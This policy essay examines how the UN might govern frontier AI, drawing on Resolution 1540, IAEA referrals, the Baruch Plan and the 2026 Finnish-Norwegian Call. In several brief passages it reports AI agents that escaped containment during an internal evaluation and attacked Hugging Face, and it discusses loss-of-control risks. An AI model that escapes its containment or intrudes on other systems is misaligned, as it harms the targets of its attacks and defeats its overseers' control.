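Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, ran a private network that sold nuclear technology to foreign governments. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the network was exposed in 2003 and that Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The weapons treaties in force at the time mainly covered the actions of states, so a private supplier might break no law in a country that had never banned the trade.

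President George W. Bush asked for a Council resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the United States circulated a draft among the permanent members that December, and they discussed it for months before the elected members or the public saw it. The United States also wanted authority to seize illicit weapons in transit, but the other members refused. After an open meeting on 22 April 2004, the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April.

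*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) sets out its main duties in its first three operative paragraphs. The first bars states from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The second requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to do so, or to help or finance the attempt. The third requires states to control "related materials" at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and controlling exports and the financing and transport behind them.

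The fourth paragraph of Resolution 1540 created a committee of all Council members, originally for two years, and asked states for a first report within six months. Experts turned the duties into a matrix, a long checklist for comparing each state's laws with the resolution. The Stimson Center notes that the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, and they may not tell it directly how best to comply. The Council set no penalties for states that ignore the resolution, but it has repeatedly extended the committee's mandate, most recently by ten years to 30 November 2032, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported. The committee must review implementation after five years and again before the mandate is due for renewal, according to VOV World.

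States were slow to report to the 1540 Committee. Only 59 of 191 member states met the October 2004 deadline, and 62 had still sent nothing by April 2006. The United Nations recorded that the total reached 185 during the committee's 2021–2022 review, when Mozambique filed its first report. The total was still 185 in August 2025, and eight states had yet to report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

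Many states that submitted reports had not fully complied. When the committee examined the first 129 reports in 2006, it found that 80 states had some export controls on relevant items and 69 had penalties for breaking them. Only 36 had laws that stopped non-state actors from acquiring the means to deliver such weapons, and 16 controlled financial services related to exports. Many governments had listed old laws written for other purposes, such as workplace safety. In 2025, the committee's chair told the Council that states had made considerable progress, but he also called full implementation "a long-term task", much as the Council had in 2006.

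According to the 2006 figures, only 38 states controlled "intangible" transfers, in which technology crosses a border without any physical goods. Almost every transfer of an AI model would be intangible, because a model is a set of files.

### What a 1540 for AI would contain

The table adapts the main clauses of Resolution 1540 to two different dangers. Both drafts are illustrations, and no government has proposed either text.

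| Resolution 1540 | AI-assisted biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace | The use of AI by non-state actors to make biological weapons threatens peace | The development of AI systems that people cannot reliably stop or correct threatens peace |
| 1. No state support for non-state actors seeking these weapons | No state shall give such actors models, computing power or data for this purpose | No state shall fund or host a frontier project that lacks the safeguards in paragraph 3 |
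| 2. Laws against making, acquiring or using the weapons | Laws against using AI to develop a biological weapon, or knowingly helping someone do so | Laws against training or releasing a system above a set capability without a licence |
| 3. Domestic controls on related materials | Developers shall test models for dangerous biological skills, restrict access to those skills and protect the files from theft; states shall control exports | Developers shall register large training runs, show that they can contain and shut down the system, and report escapes |
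| 4. A committee, with first reports in six months | An extra chapter in states' reports to the existing committee | A new committee with technical staff |
| 5. No change to existing treaties or agencies | No change to the Biological Weapons Convention | No comparable treaty or agency to preserve |
| 6–7. Control lists, and help for states that ask | Lists of dangerous biological capabilities; help with testing | Capability thresholds, with frequent revision; help with testing |

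The biological draft works fairly well, partly because much of it is already law. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use, so the ban already covers a group that designs a pathogen with a chatbot. The new part would be the third paragraph, requiring governments to impose duties on AI developers whose products might help such a group.

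Even that might not need a new resolution. The Council defined "related materials" to include technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce the weapons. If a government put the files of a biologically capable model on its own list, the existing duties to secure them and control their export would arguably apply. This reading is an inference from the definition, but it would let willing states begin without a Council vote. It would not help much with open-source models, since export controls do little once anyone can download the files.

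The loss-of-control draft has a problem with the term "non-state actor", which Resolution 1540 defines as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. That definition fits a terrorist cell or the Khan network, but it does not easily fit OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese developer, which train their models openly and lawfully. A company licensed by its own government would fall outside it altogether. The drafters would have to drop the non-state category and regulate all developers, including state laboratories.

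Resolution 1540 also relies on other agreements. Treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, and an agency checks compliance with the chemical one. No equivalent treaty covers loss of control of AI, so the Council would have to decide itself which systems are too dangerous and what counts as adequate containment. If it avoided those questions and asked for "appropriate" and "effective" measures, as it did in 2004, each government would judge its own performance. Ahlström criticises this vagueness even in rules on weapons of mass destruction. Governments agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but they disagree about how much to restrain AI companies, and a government content with voluntary promises could call them effective.

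The greatest difference is in whom the rules would burden. In 2004 the permanent members wrote rules that did not restrict their own arsenals. Ahlström notes that the Council urged states to carry out the weapons treaties but left out disarmament by the states that already have such weapons. A resolution on loss of control would most burden companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto it.

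Such a resolution would still make sense if those two governments first agreed on limits of their own. Developers could then evade the limits by moving to a third country, and a Chapter VII resolution could close off that option in every country at once. The Council would be extending an agreement between the leading AI powers to everyone else, which is closer to what it did in 2004.

### Whether the Council may legislate

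Many states thought in 2004 that the Council was exceeding its powers. At the open meeting that April, most speakers agreed with the draft's aim, but most also had reservations about fifteen governments making general law for everyone else. India objected that the Council wanted both to define the rules and to monitor compliance, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Some states added that the resolution would oblige their parliaments to pass laws they had had no say in.

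Lawyers were already debating whether the Council could legislate. Paul Szasz wrote in 2002 that it had started to do so, and Stefan Talmon examined it as a "world legislator" in 2005. Neither rejected the practice outright, and Talmon accepted it within limits. Matthew Happold was more critical in 2003. Critics on his side argue that Chapter VII allows the Council to act like a police force in a particular crisis, but that permanent rules for the whole world need the consent of the states they bind.

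Ahlström replies that this restriction comes from the Council's past practice, not from the Charter. Article 39 does not require a particular country or crisis, and Article 41's list of measures is open-ended. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal read the Council's powers broadly when it upheld the Council's power to create it, since the Charter does not mention creating tribunals either. States gave their consent in advance when they joined the UN.

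A narrower objection is that Articles 11 and 26 of the UN Charter give the General Assembly and the Council only an advisory or planning role in regulating states' armaments in general. The International Court of Justice has also held that states are bound only by the arms limits they accept. This could be a serious obstacle to a Council resolution on military AI, but the objection is much weaker against rules aimed at terrorists or rules for commercial models, which are not armaments in any ordinary sense.

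The Council's defenders have the better legal argument, and later practice has strengthened it. Nearly every state has reported under Resolution 1540, including many that disliked how it came about. In 2014 the Council legislated again, ordering states to make it a crime to travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Ahlström, writing when about a third of members had never reported, thought acceptance was still far from universal. The number of reports since then suggests wider acceptance, though governments may report to avoid embarrassment without conceding that the Council may legislate.

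The complaint about fairness is harder to answer for AI. Almost no government defends a private right to own nerve gas, but most want an AI industry and fear that others will shut them out of it. At the Council's 2025 meeting on Resolution 1540, Pakistan warned that export control groups must not become exclusive clubs serving commercial interests, and China demanded fewer restrictions on peaceful technology for developing countries. A draft resolution on AI that the permanent members negotiated in private for months would confirm those suspicions. Its sponsors could reduce the problem by consulting other states from the start, though this would slow the drafting.

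### Whether states could comply

Even after the resolution passed, getting states to carry it out would be difficult. Most states that missed the early reporting deadlines for Resolution 1540 were developing countries. Over half of those that still had not reported in 2006 were in Africa, and many of the rest were small Pacific islands. Some had no trade in the relevant goods and saw little reason to write laws about them. Others lacked lawyers, border equipment or officials with time to fill in the forms. States were still asking for help in 2025, when the committee's chair told the Council that 24 of them had submitted 33 requests.

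Governments would find AI rules harder to enforce than export controls. A customs officer can learn to recognise a controlled valve, but testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon requires specialists whom even rich governments struggle to hire. The 1540 Committee's expert group had only six of its nine intended members in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026). A group that size could not review AI laws in 193 countries, let alone examine models.

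This objection is weaker than it looks for duties on developers, because very few countries have a company that trains frontier models. The states that had reported under Resolution 1540 by 2006 accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods, and AI development is probably even more concentrated. Most governments could comply by passing a short law on misuse and naming a contact point for emergencies. Gaps in national laws would matter more if someone stole a model, since the thief could run it anywhere with enough computing power and no law against it.

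Political obstruction may be a bigger problem than lack of money. The 1540 Committee could not agree on a programme of work for 2025. South Korea asked whether the committee's checklist, last revised in 2017, still suited new technology. The United States accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events on sensitive subjects, including the development of synthetic pathogens, a risk very close to the one an AI resolution would address. Russia replied that the committee must not take on oversight functions or bring in topics such as digital development and information security. A permanent member can therefore vote for a resolution and later obstruct the committee meant to apply it.

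### Lesser steps open to the Council

The Council could do several useful things without a Chapter VII resolution. For example, it could issue a presidential statement recognising that certain uses of AI endanger international peace and asking the Secretary-General to report on them. The nearest model is the October 2024 statement on scientific developments, the Council's first text specifically about technology and peace. According to Security Council Report, negotiators cut three things from earlier drafts: references to expert advice, encouragement for the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports, and the word "anticipate". Members accepted the general principle but removed most of what would have changed their work. A statement on AI would be worth having only if it kept at least one such practical request.

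A standing agenda item would make it easier for the Council to return to AI without finding a new reason each time, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation doubts that the permanent members agree enough to create one. The history of small arms also suggests that progress would be slow. The Netherlands put that subject on the Council's agenda in 1999, and members adopted six presidential statements over the next eight years. They did not adopt the first resolution on small arms in general until 2013, after 14 years, which is a very long time in AI.

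Regular briefings by scientists would be easier to arrange. Slovenia proposed such briefings on AI in 2025, and the Stimson Center considers this a practical way forward. The Scientific Panel could supply the speakers. If some members objected, others could set up an informal expert group. Britain set one up on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany helped set one up on climate in 2020, both without a formal Council text. Such a group cannot speak for the Council, but it can make sure diplomats have read the evidence before a crisis.

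The most useful small step would probably be for the Council to ask any government that learns of a serious AI incident with effects abroad to notify the affected state and the Secretary-General within, say, 72 hours. The notice would need to cover what the system did, whether it was still running and what the recipient should check, but could leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack. Because this would be a request, it would not need an Article 39 finding, and the Council could make it in a presidential statement.

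States could send these notices through the existing directory of contact points for cyber emergencies. Russia, usually the member most opposed to a Council role in technology, urged Lebanon to use that directory after thousands of pagers exploded there in September 2024, so voluntary notification is one of the few ideas in this area that Russia might accept. A victim can already raise an attack with the Council, as Lebanon did by letter, but only if it knows the attack happened. The developer's government will often be best placed to tell it, but under a voluntary system that government could stay silent.

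## The case for a new international agency with powers to inspect

The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 relies mainly on what governments choose to report. Supporters of a new agency want it to have its own technical staff, who could examine a laboratory's safeguards directly and revise the standards as the technology changes. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites and can report a country to the Security Council.

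### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council's meeting on frontier AI, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for a new institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites the recent intrusions by AI systems and makes one demand each of companies, governments and the UN's members.

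Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation to draw on. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

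Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's wording is much weaker than that comparison suggests. An institution could "enable" verification by publishing test methods or approving private evaluators, without sending anyone into a data centre. Convening states leaves open what they may decide. Some press reports overstate the text. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, for example, describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks.

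The Call also does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, and it is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to set capability thresholds, and then someone would have to notice that a model had crossed one. The developer will normally know first, so the trigger would work only if developers had a duty to report the crossing or outsiders had a right to test the models.

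Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the official announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gave the number of countries as 20. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Nine more soon followed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

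No permanent member of the Security Council was among the first signatories, not even France, which was about to chair the Council's meeting on the same dangers. Three elected members did sign: Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build most frontier models. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, notes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mainly use AI that others develop. Many analysts quoted there doubt that a standards body would achieve much without American and Chinese support, and the US government has rejected the idea.

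Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and encouraged member states to explore the institution. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says the body would also keep a register of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. Developers would have to adopt strict containment at once, before governments set up formal oversight, and frontier models would start out with no connection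 to outside networks. The proposal is narrower than the Call, and inspectors could check on a visit whether a system is really cut off.

Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting held by Stubb and Støre, which Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) dates to 28 October. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states would next discuss possible international mechanisms. Five weeks after the launch, the most concrete proposal under discussion was a voluntary pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as aviation does. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested the pilot, which would test ways of sharing this information securely before governments attempted a wider system.

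AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks this approach is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told journalists that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion now, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He is right about the delay. The IAEA opened in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. But prosecuting a company in Brussels or Washington does little about a developer in a country unwilling to prosecute. Governments can also enforce their own laws while they negotiate, so Spielkamp's argument is mainly a reason not to wait for an agency before enforcing them.

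### The main designs

Researchers had worked out several versions of an AI agency before the Call. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared four possible institutions. A commission would establish what experts agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A governance organisation, the only one of the four that resembles an inspectorate, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

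Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *International AI Institutions* and sorted the proposals into seven functions:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising a crisis and responding to emergencies
- running joint research
- distributing benefits and access

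The Call's institution would do some of the third task, contribute to the fourth by enabling verification, and approach the fifth by convening states. These tasks need different people and different degrees of trust. A government might let an agency write test standards years before letting the agency's staff examine an unreleased model from the country's leading company. A single organisation with all these functions could therefore be slow to start.

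Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. It would inspect national regulators, which would inspect developers. Aviation already works partly this way, since the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise safety. The arrangement should be easier to accept because it keeps foreign officials away from a company's most valuable files.

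Certification depends on a capable national system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a system in which developers report training runs larger than any yet carried out. Belfield puts the largest so far at 10^26 operations, the calculations used to train a model. Independent evaluators, mainly government AI safety institutes, would test the resulting models. The tests would cover dangerous dual-use skills, security and loss of control.

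The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wants to stop the most dangerous AI development altogether. Under its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a hundredth of Belfield's figure, so the ban would cover models weaker than ones already in use. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered and monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade, such as work on more efficient training methods.

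| Design | What inspectors examine | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Compliance with safety standards, by states and perhaps developers | Left open | Left open; a state might lose access to advanced AI |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | A country's AI rules and how well it enforces them | The organisation, by granting or withdrawing certification | Other states bar imports that rely on AI from that country, and may stop selling it chips |
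| Halt (MIRI's draft) | Chips, training runs and some research | Coalition members, with a joint technical body | Pressure that can rise from sanctions to sabotage or an attack on a facility |

Each design would struggle to penalize the most powerful states. Trade restrictions could work well against a small country that depends on foreign markets and chips, but they would work badly against the United States, because a country that refused American software and everything made with it would probably suffer more than the Americans. MIRI's draft includes physically stopping a project as a penalty, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's project could start the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent. The draft therefore relies on Washington and Beijing wanting the halt themselves, and MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

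### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried something this ambitious once before. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to plan the control of nuclear energy. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs at the time.

Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee to decide what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal chaired its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and many of the same plants can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of national operators who had strong reasons to mislead them.

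Their answer was international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants itself and license safer work to national bodies. This would reduce the need to spy on everyone, because if only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory.

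President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority, but when he addressed the Commission on 14 June 1946, he also demanded swift and certain penalties for violators and said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. It would hand over its knowledge in stages along the way.

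Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later, and it reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violations. International control would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed in return for promises that nobody could yet check. The following year the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared plants, which the Western members considered too weak.

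On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote didn't settle the matter, because the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the majority's proposals, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

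Neither side would take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets would also have given up their veto in bodies where the Americans could usually count on a majority. Soviet scientists were already working on a weapon. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and many in Congress did not want to share any secrets. Historians still disagree about whether either government expected the other to agree.

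The fight over the veto was probably unnecessary. Acheson wrote later that the punishment clause added nothing and made Soviet acceptance almost impossible. Nobody could have punished the Soviet Union without a war, and a voting rule would hardly have stopped states that were ready for war. An AI treaty that removed the veto for breaches would face the same difficulty with the United States or China.

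In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the plan with AI in mind. They stress that a radical scheme won serious support from hard-headed officials within a year of Hiroshima, so a proposal that sounds impossible now may seem possible after a shock. They also point out that secrecy fed distrust between governments and kept informed people out of the debate. Both points apply to frontier AI, where a few companies hold the most important facts.

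Current proposals give the ownership idea too little attention. A data centre can train a medical model one month and a dangerous one the next. The same kind of problem led Acheson's advisers away from inspection, and joint ownership of the largest data centres would address it in the same way. But private shareholders own most of the infrastructure for frontier AI, while the American government owned its bomb plants in 1946 and could have handed them over.

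### How the IAEA can refer a country to the Council

The IAEA originally offered to help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes if they let it check that they did not divert the material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection compulsory for every member without nuclear weapons. Each of these states declares its nuclear material to the agency, and inspectors compare the declaration with records, measurements and what they find on site.

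Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how the agency responds to non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach immediately and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend the state's rights as a member. No country has a veto on the Board, and a simple majority can refer a case.

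Those penalties would not deter a government determined to build a bomb, so anything stronger has to come from the Council. The Council has never had to act on a referral of a permanent member. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes, and does not oblige them to accept inspections, though all five have volunteered some civilian sites. An agency for frontier AI would have to start with two of the countries that the nuclear system exempts, the United States and China, because they have most of what it would need to inspect.

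### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections for years before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors regularly checked declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme elsewhere in the same complex. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat. By then the Security Council had passed Resolution 687 under Chapter VII, which ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors far wider access. The IAEA Board reported Iraq to the Council in July 1991, three months after the resolution, so the referral did not cause the enforcement.

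With the Council's full backing, the inspectors destroyed the programme's equipment and removed its weapons-usable material from the country. They left in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later without a new resolution, and American investigators afterwards confirmed that the programme had not restarted. The inspectors' correct findings could not stop a permanent member that had already decided to invade.

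In 1992, the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the agency's samples. North Korea refused access to two suspect sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council passed a resolution, with China abstaining, that called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. Direct talks with the United States produced a freeze in 1994 that lasted about eight years. When the freeze collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the Board referred the case again in February 2003. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than thirteen years after the first referral.

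The sanctions grew much harsher over the next eleven years, with Chinese and Russian votes, and North Korea carried out five more tests. From 2009 a panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions, including by smuggling oil and stealing cryptocurrency. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia, which the panel was examining over reported arms deals with North Korea, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, and the panel ended on 30 April. The sanctions are still binding, but the Council no longer has independent experts to report violations. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team that October, without a Council mandate.

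The panel's end is a strong argument for giving an AI agency its own treaty. A permanent member can close a Council panel by vetoing its renewal, but Russia could not close the IAEA.

Iran's case went further. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there in 2002. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010. Together with American and European measures, these sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement in 2015 that capped its enrichment and gave inspectors unusually close access. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its sanctions.

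The negotiators also got around the veto with a mechanism that diplomats called "snapback". Under Resolution 2231, any state still in the agreement could complain of serious non-performance. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

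The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the following day, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

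Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China say that this was legally void, so two of Iran's major trading partners may not enforce them. Snapback is still the most useful precedent here for AI. If the permanent members ever accepted limits on frontier AI, they could agree at the same time on consequences for a breach, which would take effect unless the Council voted to stop them. They would have to write that rule before anyone knew who would break the limits.

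The three cases suggest that referral works best as leverage in a negotiation. It helped produce the agreement with Iran, but it had little effect on North Korea, which China was unwilling to see collapse, and the outcome in Iraq was due mostly to a military defeat. Referral is also slow. Iran faced its first UN sanctions more than four years after the revelations of 2002, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face in five days.

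### What an agency could achieve without enforcement

Critics conclude from this record that an agency is only as strong as the Council behind it. They are right about deliberate breaches by a major power. Even if an agency's board voted by a large majority to refer the United States or China to the Council, that country could veto every measure.

However, nobody ordered the intrusions of 2026. The developers' containment failed, and an experienced inspector might have found the weakness before the agents did. A company that learns of such a flaw usually has its own reasons to fix it. Wong's comparison with aviation fits these cases well, because aviation investigators who study near misses improve safety largely by telling everyone else what to check.

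Inspection can also help a government convince others that it is telling the truth. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. IAEA inspectors examined its records and sites to confirm the account, which required no enforcement. An AI developer that had slowed down might also want to be inspected, since its rivals would otherwise have little reason to believe it.

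An inspection agency with too little access can give false reassurance, as the IAEA's visits to Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site did before 1991. The IAEA later drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look beyond declared sites in states that accept it. An AI agency that could inspect only the models and data centres companies chose to show it would repeat the earlier mistake. Whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run at all is a separate technical question.

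The countries behind the Call could begin without the United States or China by setting conditions on sales. Few of them have a frontier developer whose laboratories they could inspect, but they do have customers. If the European Union, Canada, Australia and Singapore all required the same independent tests before a frontier model went on sale, a company would have to pass them or give up those markets. That would give an agency real access to models before release. It would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal evaluation.

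## The case for the General Assembly and rules open to every state

Supporters of the General Assembly argue that rules on a technology that affects everyone need everyone's consent, and the Assembly gives each UN member one vote. With a Security Council resolution, fifteen states would be making rules for all 193. Similarly, if the European Union, Canada, Australia and Singapore agreed on tests for frontier AI, companies might well sell the tested version everywhere, though most of the world's governments would have had no part in writing the tests.

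Part of the argument is about fairness. No company in Barbados builds frontier models, but Barbadians would share the damage if a model escaped control. Their prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly in September 2026 that AI must be "governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). No African, Latin American or Caribbean country has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

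Letting every state help write the rules could also make them work better. A stolen model can run almost anywhere, so a ban needs enforcement even in countries with no AI industry to protect, and governments have more reason to enforce a rule they helped to write. Resolution 1540 gives this some support, since many states resented how the Council made it and were slow to report. But most of the late reporters were poor or very small, and taking part in the negotiations would not have given them more officials to prepare the reports.

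### The 118 states outside the main initiatives

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI, drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), compared the membership of seven leading initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the statements from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 states, most of them developing countries, took part in none.

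The figure is striking, but it depends on what the Advisory Body chose to count. It left out UN agreements, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, so the 118 states did have a part in some discussions of AI. The G7 also excludes nearly every state by design. If the aim is to stop a handful of developers from losing control of their systems, leaving out 118 states with no such developers may do little harm. The exclusion matters more for rules on who can buy advanced chips, whose languages a model handles well, or when a developer must tell a foreign government about an intrusion.

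The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries use AI, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It considered an international agency with its own powers but decided not to recommend one yet. The Assembly has since set up the panel and the dialogue.

### What the Assembly has built

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted it and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution encourages governments, companies and researchers to develop rules for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and asks richer countries to help others use it. Its strongest passage, quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution*, is a pledge to stop using AI systems that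 cannot operate in line with human rights law, but the resolution created no body to decide which systems those are.

China sponsored the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It called for wealthy countries to help poorer ones gain skills, infrastructure and an equal chance to benefit from AI. Its emphasis on development differed from the American resolution's emphasis on trustworthiness, but each government could accept the other's text because neither text imposed a duty.

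In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they promised to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact to limit UN involvement in states' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

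Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work, which lasted until August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly adopted the result, again by consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected help building its members' capacity. The European Union had pressed for the Panel's scientific independence and for a role for companies and civil society in the Dialogue.

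Under the resolution, the Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They publish an annual summary report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. They may describe what policies would do, but they do not recommend any.

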